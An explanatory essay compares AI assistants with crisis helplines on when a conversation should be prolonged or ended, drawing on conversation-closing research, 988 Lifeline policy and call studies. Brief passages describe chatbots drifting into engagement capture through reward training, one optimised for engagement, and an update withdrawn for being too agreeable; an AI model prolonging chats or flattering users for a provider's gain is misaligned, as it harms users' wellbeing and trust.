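# When should an AI assistant keep a user talking, and when should it let them go?

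## Why is it hard to tell care from engagement capture?

An AI assistant is a program that answers written or spoken messages in ordinary language. Some, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are general-purpose assistants that people use for anything from tax forms to heartbreak. Others are companion apps, which companies sell as friends, partners or confidants. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that more than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, and Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* reports that an appreciable portion of conversations with Claude touch on sensitive or deeply personal matters. The assistant's replies affect when these conversations end. Telephone crisis lines have dealt with a similar problem, judging when to end a conversation, for decades.

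Two invented exchanges show the difficulty. In the first, a man talking to a crisis line late at night says he is tired and should probably go. The counsellor asks him to stay a little longer because she wants to hear what he will do after he hangs up. In the second, a woman types goodnight to a companion app, and the app replies that it has one more thing to share with her. Both replies prolong the conversation just after the other person has tried to leave.

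Most people would trust the counsellor and suspect the app, but the justification comes mostly from context rather than from the words themselves. If the woman had asked the app that morning to remind her about her medication at bedtime, its reply would be kind. If the counsellor's employer paid her by the minute, the counsellor's reply would look worse.

Engagement is how much a person uses a product, which companies measure in time, messages or return visits. Engagement capture means prolonging use in a way that serves the provider and that the user would not endorse on reflection. Care here means prolonging or ending a conversation because that serves the user's interests. To tell them apart, one has to ask whose interests the next turn is meant to serve and whether the user would later endorse it.

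A conversation is engagement capture only if the provider profits from prolonging it and the user isn't glad of it later. A provider may profit from an evening's chat that the user is glad of the next day, in which case it has simply made a product people like. A conversation that drags on without benefiting anyone is a misjudgement, and a very common one.

The words "on reflection" matter because people can want something in the moment that conflicts with what they want overall. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025), a conceptual paper that proposes causes of harm without testing them, gives the example of handing a cigarette to someone who wants one now but also wants to stop smoking. A user who is still chatting at two in the morning may likewise want to read the next message and also want to be asleep. Message counts record only the first want. The test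 of endorsement is a good definition, but it is hard to apply. Asking the user the next day might reveal the second want, but the answer would come too late to guide the assistant during that chat. If she has come to depend on the app, that dependence may also distort her later judgement.

The length of a conversation is far easier to measure, but it doesn't show whether the assistant is caring for the user or capturing their attention. A user may stay for a long time because they are working through a hard decision, or leave quickly because the assistant brushed them off with a phone number. *Large-scale Analysis of Counseling Conversations*, a study of counselling by text message, found that the more successful counsellors got through the early stages faster and spent more of the conversation on solving the problem, a difference that total minutes would not show. Anthropic writes that the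 most useful interaction might be a short one, and OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) describes less time in the product as often "a sign it worked". The qualifier "often" matters because a chatbot that hurried every distressed user out of the conversation would also do very well on that measure.

### How people close a conversation

Ending a conversation takes more work than it seems to. *Opening up Closings* (1973), the classic account by the sociologists Emanuel Schegloff and Harvey Sacks, draws on tapes and transcripts of naturally occurring talk. It begins with the rules for taking turns, under which one person speaks at a time and somebody else's turn begins whenever the speaker reaches a possible end. These rules don't provide for an end to the talk, so they generate "an indefinitely extendable string of turns". Falling silent doesn't end the conversation either, because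 the other person attributes the silence to whoever fell silent and looks for a meaning in it, such as anger or pique.

People coordinate the end of a conversation with a pair of goodbyes. Schegloff and Sacks call this an adjacency pair: two utterances by different speakers, where the first calls for the second, as a question calls for an answer. Both goodbyes are needed because the second shows the first speaker that the other person has understood and agrees to stop now. Someone who says goodbye and leaves no room for a reply seems brusque.

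A speaker also can't say the first goodbye at just any point. People usually lead up to it with what Schegloff and Sacks call a possible pre-closing, a drawn-out "We-ell" or an "O.K." that takes up a whole turn and adds nothing to the topic. By passing in this way, the speaker gives the other person a free turn to raise anything still unsaid. The closing begins only if that person passes too, with an "O.K." of their own. In one eighty-five-page transcript, the first possible pre-closing came on page twenty. Schegloff and Sacks did not regard this as a failure, since a pre-closing is meant to let people say what they came to say.

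The companion app in the invented exchange therefore did nothing strange in form. Human conversation has a place for one more thing, and the place is right after somebody moves to leave. The counsellor used the same opening. (A user who has already typed goodnight has gone a step further than "We-ell", but people do reopen conversations there as well.)

The wording of a closing is no better a guide to motive. Callers in the transcripts said things like "I'll letchu go", and the people they called mentioned how much the call must be costing, so each gave the other's interests as the reason to stop. Some of them no doubt meant it. A speaker can also say "I gotta go", which may interrupt a topic halfway and doesn't invite anything further.

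A chatbot has no other commitments, so unless its developers have built in some reason to stop, the user has to do all the work of ending the conversation. It also replies to every message, including farewells, and if the reply contains a question, the user is normally expected to answer. Knox and colleagues make a related point about whole relationships with AI companions, which lack the natural endpoints that death, distance and changing lives give to human ones.

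Care is easier to tell from engagement capture when a conversation has a single purpose. Schegloff and Sacks observe that when someone calls about one matter, the end of that matter is the proper time to close the call, and a caller who doesn't go along with a move to close may not be satisfied with the answer. Much of what people ask a general-purpose assistant has a single purpose, while an evening's talk with a companion app mostly doesn't.

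### Do conversations end when people want them to?

In two studies published in 2021, the psychologist Adam Mastroianni, with Daniel Gilbert and other colleagues, tested whether practice since childhood makes people good at ending conversations when they want to. He later described the studies in *Do conversations end when people want them to?*, on his blog Experimental History.

In the first study, the researchers surveyed 806 people online about their most recent conversation, usually with a spouse, relative or friend. Only 17 percent said it had ended when they first felt ready to stop. Another 48 percent said it had gone on too long, and 34 percent had never felt ready to stop. On average, the conversation's actual length differed from what people wanted by seven minutes, or 56 percent of the conversation.

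The survey covered only one person from each conversation, and outside interruptions, such as a train or a boss arriving, may have ended some of them. So the researchers brought 366 people into a laboratory in pairs and told them to talk for as long as they liked, between one and 45 minutes. Everyone had other tasks for the rest of the hour, so ending the conversation early didn't let them go home early. The researchers had to stop 57 of the 183 pairs at 45 minutes. The other 252 people ended their own conversations, and they were no more likely than the people in the survey to say the conversation ended when they wanted. Sixteen percent said it did, 52 percent had wanted it to end sooner and 31 percent had wanted it to last longer.

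Having both halves of each conversation, the researchers could see why. Partners' preferred endings lay ten minutes apart on average, so in most pairs no stopping point could have pleased both. They also could not read each other. People's guesses about when their partner wanted to leave were off by nine minutes, or 64 percent of the conversation. About 2 percent of conversations ended when both people wanted, according to Harvard Gazette's *Know why conversations either seem too short or too long?* (2021), and only 30 percent when even one of them did. In almost half the pairs, by Mastroianni's account, the partners agreed that it had been too long or agreed that it had been too short, and still missed the mark. (The Gazette gives 46 percent for the first and 10 percent for the second, which comes to more than half and is hard to square with the other figures.)

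Mastroianni says conversations mostly last the wrong amount of time, either too long or too short, and objects to the many newspaper reports that they go on too long. He also warns against averaging people's wishes, because a person can want to talk for hours more but can't want to have talked for less than zero minutes. The results also call for caution because participants either took an online survey or turned up in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for $15, and they reported their wishes from memory. A wish to leave might also have been passing, but when the researchers asked about this in a further study, 91 percent of those who had felt ready to leave said the feeling lasted to the end.

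About half the people in these conversations stayed longer than they wanted, even though the conversations were mostly friendly and nobody was selling anything. So a user staying in a chat with an AI assistant longer than they wanted is weak evidence of capture. Showing capture would take more, such as a pattern across many users that lines up with what the provider earns.

The study also weakens the idea that an assistant could just read a user's exit signals, which are anything the user says or does that shows they want to stop. A goodbye is among the clearest of these, yet Mastroianni concludes that even when someone says how great it has been to talk, the moment they wanted to leave may be long past or well ahead. That is a reason to be modest about inferring wishes, but hardly a reason to override a plain goodbye. Another of his findings supports accepting the goodbye, since people who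 thought the conversation was too short were as happy as those who thought it was just right, and happier than those who thought it was too long. He advises erring on the side of leaving sooner because people can usually talk more later, though that may not be true of a crisis call.

### How developers train a chatbot on human feedback

When a person keeps a conversation going, we can work out whose interest they are acting in by asking about their motives, but for a chatbot much of the answer lies in how its developers trained it.

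Developers begin with a large language model, a program that learns to predict the next word across a huge collection of text. It can continue almost any passage but has no special tendency to be helpful. The developers then collect many human judgements, usually by asking people to read two replies to the same message and mark the better one.

Developers use the comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any reply a score. They fit it so that the gap between two scores predicts which reply people will choose. In the standard formula, the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. Equal scores mean an even chance, a lead of one point means about 73 percent, and a lead of two points means about 88 percent. The chatbot then writes many replies, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure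 adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring kinds of reply more likely.

The reward signal is the score that training pushes a model to raise. It can come from paid raters, other AI models acting as judges, automatic checks of right and wrong answers, or data from live use, such as a thumbs-up or a further message from the user. Training works the same way whatever the score measures. Knox and colleagues cite XiaoIce, a chatbot with millions of users, as one that its makers explicitly optimised for engagement.

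Every such score is a proxy, something measurable used in place of what one wants to know. A rater's preference on reading a reply is used as a proxy for benefit to the user, but a rater can prefer a reply that doesn't benefit the user. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too agreeable. It said afterwards that it had changed how it uses feedback and was working on measures of long-term usefulness, beyond whether the user liked an answer in the moment.

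Engagement capture can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose raters slightly prefer replies that end with a friendly question. Training then produces a chatbot that ends its replies this way, users answer the questions, and chats grow longer. If the users would rather have gone to bed, and the provider gains from the extra hour, this is engagement capture. A transcript would look the same whether or not the company intended this. Asking the chatbot for its reasons does not help much either, because the same kind of training shaped how it answers.

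### What longer use is worth to a provider

Whether the provider gains from longer conversations depends on how it charges. Under a flat monthly subscription, an extra hour of chat brings in no money that day, and the company has to pay for the computing. The company earns money when users renew, so it wants them to keep coming back. OpenAI says it looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to, and that people it helps will "decide to subscribe for the long haul". Return visits are a reasonable sign of usefulness, but they are as ambiguous as long sessions, since people also return to things they wish they could leave alone.

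Advertising ties revenue to use more directly, because a company can show ads only to people who are using its product. OpenAI began running ads in ChatGPT early in 2026. By the end of August they were earning revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reported that in early December OpenAI's finance chief put the rate at $3 billion after a Cyber Monday spike, up from $2 billion before the holidays. The article questioned whether that pace would last.

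Anthropic argues that ads create an incentive to optimise for how long people spend and how often they return, even when the ads are separate from the answers. Anthropic makes its money from subscriptions and business contracts and competes with OpenAI, so it has its own reasons to stress the contrast, and subscriptions also create an incentive to bring users back. Ad revenue also doesn't simply rise with time spent in the chat. OpenAI bills advertisers per click, according to AdNews' *OpenAI upgrades ChatGPT Ads* (2026), and a click tends to take the user out of the chat. OpenAI also says that its guardrails help keep ads out of emotionally vulnerable contexts, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026). A lonely late-night conversation may therefore earn no ad revenue, but it could build a habit that brings the same person back to ask about something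 advertisers sell, such as running shoes.

An app can sell virtual gifts or extra messages only while the user is present, and a user who feels attached to the character is more likely to buy them. Because a warm reply can also bring in revenue, it is very hard to tell whether the warmth is care or a sales tactic.

A crisis line is in nearly the opposite position. Ten more minutes with one caller take up a counsellor's time and may leave another caller waiting, so her service bears the burden when she asks the man to stay.

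## How do crisis lines decide when to stay on and when to end a call?

The counsellor who asked the tired man to stay might work for the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline. People in the United States can reach it by calling or texting 988 or through a chat on its website. Since 988 launched in July 2022, the Lifeline has received 23.3 million contacts, including 15.8 million calls, according to KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026). More than 200 independent centres answer them. A nonprofit runs the network for the federal government, and each centre must have a written policy consistent with the Lifeline's national one.

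The national rules set out what a counsellor must learn about the caller's safety and what she should try to arrange before the call ends. They don't set a length for the call, which lasts as long as those steps take.

### The rules, step by step

The 988 Lifeline's *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2022), last revised in June 2024, sets the binding requirements. Its supplemental guide, *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)*, defines the terms. The policy was due for review in May 2026, but the Lifeline's *Research and Evaluation* page still has the 2024 version.

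Counsellors must practise active engagement with everyone who makes contact. The guide defines this as intentional behaviour that establishes a connection with the person. According to the guide, this connection lets the counsellor assess the risk accurately and work with the person on their safety. The technology industry uses "engagement" very differently, to mean time spent. A two-hour call would score well on that measure, but it would be poor active engagement if the counsellor learned nothing and agreed nothing with the person.

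In every conversation, counsellors must also ask whether the person has had thoughts of suicide "in the past few days, including today" and whether the person has "taken any action" to harm themselves that day. Counsellors can put these questions in their own words. The guide recommends asking them within about the first five minutes of a call, or the first five to seven messages of a chat or text conversation, because the person may have already begun an attempt and need help before talking further.

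If the caller answers no to both questions, they may have called about something else, and the policy doesn't require her to assess the risk of suicide further. If they have been thinking about suicide, she must complete a safety assessment covering four topics: the desire to die, the intent to act, the capability to do so, and "buffers", such as reasons for living or people close by. *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (Gould, Lake and colleagues, 2016) explains the reasoning behind these topics. Suicidal desire is fairly common and doesn't by itself signal immediate danger, but desire together with both intent and capability does. When a caller has the desire and only one of the other two, the judgement may depend on the buffers.

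If the caller has done something to harm themselves that day, the counsellor must find out whether an attempt is in progress. The counsellor needs to act urgently if it is, or if they judge the caller to be at imminent risk. The guide defines a caller as being at imminent risk when their present state is so closely connected in time to actions that could lead to suicide that, without intervention, they are likely to seriously harm or kill themselves in the very near future.

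The policy requires the counsellor to first try to involve the caller in securing their own safety, and to use the least invasive intervention that will work. That could mean agreeing a plan, bringing in a relative, or asking for a mobile crisis team, which provides mental health help in person. She may send emergency services without the caller's agreement only as a last resort, when the caller remains unwilling or unable to act or an attempt is already under way, and in those cases she must. A supervisor must be available at all hours to advise her, and a supervisor reviews every dispatch of emergency services, ideally within 72 hours, to see whether a less invasive approach could have worked.

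The Lifeline divides a conversation into three phases. In the first, the counsellor connects with the person and addresses their immediate safety. In the second, the counsellor listens to the person's story, fills in any gaps and develops a safety plan with them. In the third, the counsellor wraps up and offers follow-up if the person needs it. Counsellors therefore train for the ending and know roughly what should come before it.

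### An invented call

Suppose the tired man has reached the Lifeline at half past eleven at night. In the first few minutes, he tells the counsellor why he called. His wife moved out in the spring, and today he lost his job. About four minutes in, she asks whether he has thought about suicide in the past few days. He says he has, including this evening. She asks whether he has done anything to harm himself today, and he says he hasn't. She now knows it is safe to go on talking, which is what she needed to learn in the first phase.

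For the next twenty minutes the counsellor mostly listens, and asks about what the caller has skipped. He has a method in mind and the means at home, but he doesn't intend to act on it tonight, and his daughter is coming on Saturday. In the Lifeline's terms, he has the desire and the capability but not the intent, and his daughter is a buffer. The counsellor judges that he isn't at imminent risk.

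Then he says he is tired and should probably go. She asks for ten more minutes, explaining that they haven't worked out what he will do after he hangs up. The Lifeline's guide says a safety plan should ideally be in writing and cover warning signs, coping strategies, distractions, personal supports, professional supports and a safe environment. His warning sign is lying awake going over the day. When that happens, he will get up and put the radio on, and if that doesn't help, he will ring his sister, who goes to bed late. He will call his doctor in the morning. He also agrees to ask his sister to come round and take away what he had thought of using.

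The counsellor reads the plan back to him, and he corrects one detail. She asks whether he would like a call tomorrow evening, and he says yes. She reminds him that he can ring again tonight if he needs to, and they say goodbye.

She had a specific reason for asking him to stay, one she could say aloud, and it no longer applied once they had a plan. If she had then gone back to discussing his marriage for another half hour, she would have needed a new reason. Reading the plan back also served as what Schegloff and Sacks call a pre-closing, because it gave him a chance to bring up anything he hadn't yet said.

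If he had refused the ten minutes, she could have offered the follow-up call and let him go. She didn't think he was at imminent risk, so the policy gave her no grounds to override him. But if he had told her he would kill himself once he hung up, she would have had to act on the same remark about being tired. Asking the two questions early also helps because a caller can hang up at any moment, and the counsellor will already know how much it matters if he does.

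If anything, counsellors are under pressure to end calls sooner. Unanswered calls generally move to a national backup centre after two minutes, and texts and chats after five, according to *Suicide Prevention* (2026), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The federal agency that funds the Lifeline measures its capacity mainly by the number of contacts, the share answered and the time taken to answer. A centre improves the last two by freeing its counsellors for the next person. None of these figures measures whether callers are safe when they hang up, so a crisis line could end up hurrying people to improve its statistics.

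### What counsellors do on the calls that go well

Much of the evidence about single calls comes from researchers who listened to them. *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?* (Drapeau, 2024), a white paper from the nonprofit that runs the Lifeline, describes one such study. In 2003 and 2004, Mishara and colleagues remotely monitored 2,611 calls to 14 American helplines. For 1,431 crisis calls, they compared what the helper did with how the caller changed by the end.

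Empathy and respect, a supportive approach with good contact, and collaborative problem solving were each associated with better outcomes. Active listening, which means reflecting a caller's words back to them, was not. In the study of text counselling described earlier, the more successful counsellors also spent more of the conversation on the problem. A helper can reflect a caller's words back for as long as the caller keeps talking, but work on a problem tends to lead to a next step, and the call can end there. However, Mishara's team measured short-term outcomes and called for research linking them to what happens to callers later.

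The observers also monitored 33 calls with a suicide attempt in progress. Emergency services went to six of these callers, and eight others changed their minds. On the remaining 19 calls, the observers saw nothing that reduced the danger. Crisis lines had been letting some people go, or only talking with them, when they needed more. Drapeau writes that this weak response led the Lifeline to draw up its guidelines for callers at imminent risk.

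Gould and colleagues looked at how counsellors applied those guidelines. From February to September 2012, 132 counsellors at eight centres filled in a form after every call in which they had judged the caller to be at imminent risk, producing reports on 491 calls. In 76.4 percent of these calls, the caller agreed to at least one step. Most often, callers agreed to do something themselves to lower the risk immediately, such as working on a safety plan, and about a quarter agreed to involve another person who could help keep them safe. In 24.6 percent of the calls, the counsellor sent emergency services without the caller's collaboration, including some calls in which the caller had agreed to another step. In 39.1 percent, the counsellor judged that the risk had fallen enough during the call that emergency services weren't needed, and in nearly all of those the caller had agreed to some other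 step.

When helpers rated engagement as high, 87.2 percent of callers agreed to a step, and helpers intervened without consent on 18.2 percent of calls. When they rated it as low, 49.6 percent of callers agreed to a step, and helpers intervened without consent on 53.7 percent of calls. The association between engagement and these outcomes held after Gould and colleagues controlled for whether an attempt was in progress, whether the caller was drunk or on drugs, and the strength of the caller's reasons for dying and sense of purpose.

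This could mean that a good connection reduces the danger, but it could equally mean that people who are closer to choosing life are easier to connect with. After each call, the same helper rated both the caller's engagement and the result, and might have remembered the engagement as better when the call had ended well. Nobody checked whether the helpers judged the risk correctly or chose the best intervention.

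The forms suggest that connection could help counsellors assess a caller's risk. In the group of calls with the least engagement, helpers marked "don't know" for most of the signs of suicidal desire on more than three quarters of the calls. A counsellor who can't get a caller to talk has little information for deciding whether he is safe to leave, so building rapport early may make a shorter call possible.

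### What callers said afterwards

In *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)*, Gould, Lake and colleagues (2025) report on interviews with 437 adults who had called one of 12 Lifeline centres while suicidal in 2020 and 2021. The interviews took place an average of 13 days after the call. Nearly 98 percent of the callers said the call had helped, and 72 percent said it had helped a lot. When asked how much it had stopped them from killing themselves, 69.6 percent said a lot and 18.5 percent said a little.

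Those numbers are remarkable, but the way callers were recruited probably inflates them. Counsellors invited people only at the end of a call, after completing the intervention, so callers who hung up angry partway through were never asked. Nor were those who needed emergency services. Of the 1,169 callers whom counsellors approached, 900 agreed to hear from the researchers, who picked 642 of them at random. The researchers could not reach 141 of these, and another 42 declined. The follow-up interviews also left out any callers who had died. The random selection doesn't bias the results, but callers who were glad of the call may have been more likely to agree to follow-up and to answer the phone two weeks later.

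This is a serious limitation for deciding when to end a call, because the sample includes only calls that reached a proper ending. The interviews can't show what happened to people who left too early or whom a counsellor let go too soon.

Within the sample, callers who rated the counsellor higher for connection, joint problem solving and attention to safety reported better results. The odds that a caller said the call had helped a lot rather than a little roughly doubled with each step up the connection scale. Gratitude surely explains some of this, since people speak well of a counsellor who helped them. Gould and colleagues reply that higher ratings also went with fewer returning suicidal thoughts, which gratitude explains less easily. That is fair, but people whose suicidal thoughts have returned may also remember the counsellor less kindly.

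Suicidal thoughts came back for 40.8 percent of the callers before the interview. An earlier study by the same group, from 2007, found 43.2 percent. In that study, callers' hopelessness, psychological pain and intent to die all fell during the call. Hopelessness and pain kept falling over the following weeks, but intent to die did not, and a caller's intent to die at the end of the call was the best predictor of suicidality weeks later. If that holds generally, a counsellor deciding whether to end a call should give more weight to what the caller now intends to do than to how calm he sounds or how long they have talked.

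### Plans and follow-up calls

Suicidal thoughts often return, so a counsellor can't sensibly wait for them to stop before ending a call. Instead, the Lifeline gives callers something to use later and, in many cases, calls them back.

Two thirds of the callers in the 2025 study said they and the counsellor had made a plan for what to do if they became suicidal again. Of those callers, 76.6 percent said the call had helped a lot, compared with 59.0 percent of callers without such a plan. Callers with a plan were also more likely to say the call had done a lot to stop them from killing themselves (73.4 percent, compared with 57.1 percent). According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *4 Years Later, 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Shows Successes and Opportunities* (2026), this pattern highlights the importance of safety planning.

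The evidence for that is weaker than it sounds. Callers with a plan were about as likely as the others to have suicidal thoughts again, although a plan is meant mainly to help a person get through such thoughts, not to prevent them. The counsellors also didn't choose at random which callers got a plan, and they may have found it easier to make one with a caller who was already recovering. Gould and colleagues cite better evidence from hospitals. Stanley and colleagues (2018) compared suicidal patients leaving emergency departments and found that safety planning was associated with less suicidal behaviour and more use of treatment. The patients with plans also received follow-up contact, so it is hard to tell how much the plan did alone.

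Follow-up makes it easier to end a call because the counsellor doesn't have to settle everything before hanging up. If a colleague will ring the next evening, the counsellor can let a tired caller sleep. In the 2012 reports, 28.9 percent of imminent-risk callers agreed to a follow-up call, as did about half of those whose risk fell enough that they needed no emergency services. A 2015 review described on the 988 Lifeline's research page found that 122 of 134 centres offered some kind of follow-up. In a 2018 study by Gould's group, 80 percent of the callers interviewed after receiving follow-up said it had stopped them from killing themselves. They had all accepted the calls and agreed to an interview, so this figure should be discounted in the same way as the 98 percent.

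A follow-up call brings the person back into contact with the service, and to anyone counting return visits it would look like successful retention. The difference is that the counsellor asks permission and the service calls for a stated reason, to check on the caller's safety or to help them reach treatment. (People who ring a helpline many times a month are a harder case, which the next section takes up.)

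### Have suicide deaths fallen?

Callers' opinions and counsellors' forms are a long way from deaths, and two studies from 2026 reached different results on those.

In April the medical journal *JAMA* published a research letter by Vishal Patel and colleagues, who used data from the years before 988 launched to project how many people aged 15 to 34 would die by suicide afterward. The models projected 39,901 deaths, and 35,529 occurred, 11 percent fewer (AJMC, 2026). The count covers about two and a half years, according to Shastri (2026) in *988 hotline linked to thousands fewer youth suicide deaths since launch*. Deaths were 18.2 percent below the projection in the states where answered calls rose most, compared with 10.6 percent below in the ten states with the lowest uptake.

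Hansen, Kannan and Zhang (2026), in *The Impact of Suicide Hotlines on Health*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, found no detectable fall in suicide deaths. Before 988, some states had been much worse than others at answering their own calls. The launch brought federal money to the centres, so the states that had been worst at answering had the most to gain. Hansen and colleagues compared the change in those states with the change in states that had been better at answering, a method economists call difference-in-differences. The worst states did start answering many more calls, but their suicide deaths didn't fall relative to the other states', and the estimates were precise enough to rule out even modest reductions in the short run.

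Patel's team compared actual suicide deaths with projected ones, so anything else that lowered suicide among young people after July 2022 would look like an effect of 988. The team tested for this in several ways. As expected, deaths among people aged 65 and over fell short of the projection by much less, 4.5 percent, and the result for young people held when the researchers left the pandemic out of the baseline, according to a news digest, *Since the 988 suicide and crisis lifeline rollout in 2022*. But deaths fell by more than a tenth even in the states with the lowest uptake, which suggests that much of the drop had little to do with how many more calls a state answered. Scientific American's *Young adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline* also cautions that the hotline alone may not explain the drop.

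The economists' comparison removes any change that affected all states alike, so it would miss any lives 988 saved equally in every state by being easy to remember. They also counted a call as unanswered if no one in the state picked up, though some of those callers would have reached a backup centre elsewhere. Part of the gain they studied may therefore be a switch from a distant counsellor to a local one.

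The two results also concern different groups of people. GAO counted more than 49,000 suicides among people of all ages in the United States in 2023, a rate of somewhat over 120,000 in two and a half years. The 4,372 missing deaths in Patel's count would be three to four percent of that, so an effect confined to the young would be much harder to see in the total.

Both studies could be right if 988 helped young people across the whole country and the extra capacity in the weaker states added little. Young people's deaths could also have fallen for other reasons. Hansen and colleagues' design better isolates the effect of more answering capacity, and its result should lower confidence that answering more calls is enough to prevent deaths. Neither study measured how counsellors handled the calls or how long they stayed on, so support for the Lifeline's three phases still depends on the weaker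 evidence from single calls.

### Staying on the line while the police are on their way

A counsellor may also keep a caller talking for a reason he would reject. Centres must confirm that the emergency services they sent have reached him, and one method in the 988 Lifeline's guide is to stay on the line until responders arrive. If he never agreed to the dispatch, the counsellor's kind questions also help to keep him where the police can find him. She should have raised the possibility of a dispatch with him, because the supervisor's review form has a box for whether she tried to get his consent. But neither the policy nor the guide requires her to tell him once she has requested emergency services.

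The Lifeline doesn't profit from those extra minutes, so this isn't engagement capture. But as with engagement capture, the person might well not approve of the conversation if he knew its purpose.

It happens on a small share of calls. Across the centres that reported such data for the fiscal years 2020 to 2023, counsellors sent emergency services on 2.0 percent of nearly two million calls, by Drapeau's count, and the dispatches that centres recorded as involuntary come to fewer than one call in a hundred. Among callers whom counsellors considered to be at imminent risk, the involuntary share was about a quarter. (Drapeau warns that centres recorded imminent risk and dispatches separately and in differing ways, so the second figure is rough.)

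Far more people fear forced intervention than experience it. In a 2023 poll of 5,052 American adults, 41 percent worried that contacting 988 would bring law enforcement, and 40 percent worried that someone would force them to go to hospital. Some of them presumably won't call, and others may call but answer the two required questions falsely, so the counsellor would base the assessment on wrong answers.

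The 988 Lifeline accepts, in a September 2024 statement about calling the police titled *Why might the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline utilize any sort of...*, that contact with emergency services can be traumatic and dangerous, that the harm falls disproportionately on some communities, and that it is questionable how well a police response prevents suicide. Counsellors' training has to cover the risk of injury or death in encounters with armed police, the shame that can keep a person from seeking help again, and the bills for an ambulance and a hospital stay, which may go to someone whose despair is partly about money.

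It keeps the practice for three reasons. People thinking of suicide are usually ambivalent until the very end, and calling a suicide prevention service seems to show the side of them that wants to live. Suicidal distress can also narrow a person's thinking until they see no other way to relieve the pain, which psychologists call cognitive constriction. Psychosis, alcohol or drugs may impair their judgement further.

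The appeal to ambivalence is sound but incomplete. Most of the callers in the 2025 interviews recalled mixed feelings, and only 16.9 percent said they had definitely wanted to die. But someone who calls for help because they want to live may still not want the police to come. The argument from narrowed thinking is stronger, because it explains why a refusal at midnight might not reflect what the caller would want a week later. It could also justify overriding nearly anyone in great distress. The Lifeline limits it by requiring imminent risk or an attempt in progress, and by requiring the counsellor to try gentler measures first.

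Applying that limit depends on the counsellor's judgement. Drapeau concedes that counsellors using the definition of imminent risk can assess the same situation differently, and cites the psychiatrist Robert Simon's complaint that talk of imminence "casts a spell of certitude where none exists". In 2007, the share of calls on which centres sent emergency services ranged from 0.5 to 8.5 percent, though differences between their callers may explain some of that range. In the 2012 reports, volunteers intervened without consent on 42.7 percent of their imminent-risk calls and paid staff on 23.7 percent. The volunteers worked far fewer hours a week on the phones, and Gould and colleagues suggest that practice gives helpers more confidence and more alternatives to try. They add that the experienced helpers may sometimes have been too slow to call for rescue.

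When a suicide attempt is under way and the caller can't or won't accept help, the case for sending emergency services is strong, because a caller who dies can't change their mind later. The case is weaker when the caller hasn't done anything yet and trained people might disagree about how much danger they are in. Asking people afterwards whether they were glad that help was sent would help show how often sending it is justified. But the 2025 interviews excluded anyone who had needed emergency services, and the researchers in 2012 saw no ethical or practical way to get consent from callers at imminent risk, so neither study includes these callers' views.

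## What do helplines do about people who call again and again?

Suppose the tired man calls the crisis line again the next night, and then most nights for a month. He is never at imminent risk, and each counsellor ends the call properly, with a plan and a goodbye. The calls together may still do him little good, and each one may keep someone else waiting. Helplines have struggled with frequent callers like him for more than fifty years, which shows that people can come to depend on a service even when it earns nothing by keeping them talking.

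The best-known figures come from Lifeline, Australia's largest crisis line. In *Frequent callers to crisis helplines* (2015), Spittal, Fedyszyn and colleagues analysed 411,725 calls made over 18 months. About 3 percent of callers, 2,594 people, made 60 percent of the calls, while more than three quarters rang only once.

Spittal and colleagues converted Lifeline's rule of thumb, 20 calls a month, into a rate of two calls every three days. They counted anyone who reached that rate over any period of a week or more as a frequent caller, so five calls in one week were enough. One phone number accounted for 3,259 calls, about six a day for the whole 18 months. The researchers had to treat each number as one person and leave out blocked numbers, which made up 41 percent of all contacts.

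A stricter threshold for who counts as a frequent caller gives a smaller share. Mishara and Côté (2024) report in *How to Help Frequent Callers to Suicide Prevention Helplines* that 185 people each called the American Lifeline at least 30 times in October 2020. They were 0.2 percent of its callers and made 7 percent of its calls.

### Why people keep calling

In 2015, two Lifeline centres in New South Wales surveyed people at the end of their calls, and 69 of them said they had rung at least 20 times in the past month. When asked what had prompted this call, 86 percent of these frequent callers said they regularly rang to tell Lifeline how they were feeling, 59 percent said they had nobody else to talk to, and 39 percent said they were in an immediate crisis. *Frequent callers to telephone helplines* (Pirkis, Middleton and colleagues, 2016) reports these answers and longer interviews with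 19 of the callers.

The interviews suggested three patterns of calling. Reactive callers rang when an outside event unsettled them. Support-seeking callers wanted emotional support because they couldn't cope with constant stress. Dependent callers, whom Pirkis and colleagues call "addicted", rang out of habit and couldn't resist the urge to call.

The classification rests on only nineteen interviews, and larger samples may not confirm it. But it is useful for deciding what to offer, because the number of calls doesn't show which kind of caller someone is. A weekly appointment might replace a nightly habit, but it might not help a reactive caller, who can't know in advance when something will upset him.

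All the interviewees were isolated, found that the calls made them want to call again, and could ring anonymously as often as they liked. Pirkis and colleagues conclude that the way helplines work reinforces frequent calling. A lonely man rings, feels better, and learns that ringing works. Because he is anonymous, the next counsellor may treat his twentieth call as his first. The same habit could form around a chatbot that was free, carried no advertising and answered at any hour. But callers' own accounts can't show how much of their calling comes from the service and how much from illness and isolation.

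LifeLine International advises crisis lines never to regard frequent callers as time wasters, though some helpline workers have suspected that these callers are merely bored or chatty. The advice appears in its practice guide, *How to Manage and Support People Who Call/Contact Crisis Support Services Frequently* (2026), and is supported by data in Lifeline Australia's *Frequent Help Seeker Project Alpha Closure Report & Recommendations* (2025). Among 874 frequent callers whom Lifeline studied in 2024, 74 percent lived alone, compared with 47 percent of its other callers, and 48 percent had a disability, compared with 26 percent.

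Frequent callers also tend to have other help already, so a counsellor who tells them to see a doctor may be recommending something they already do. Middleton (2017), in *Frequent Users of Crisis Helplines*, found that they visited doctors, psychologists and emergency departments more than other callers did, but were less satisfied with their access to these services. *Users' Perspectives on Crisis Helplines in Relation to Professional Mental Health Services* raises the possibility that some prefer a volunteer who treats them as a person rather than a patient.

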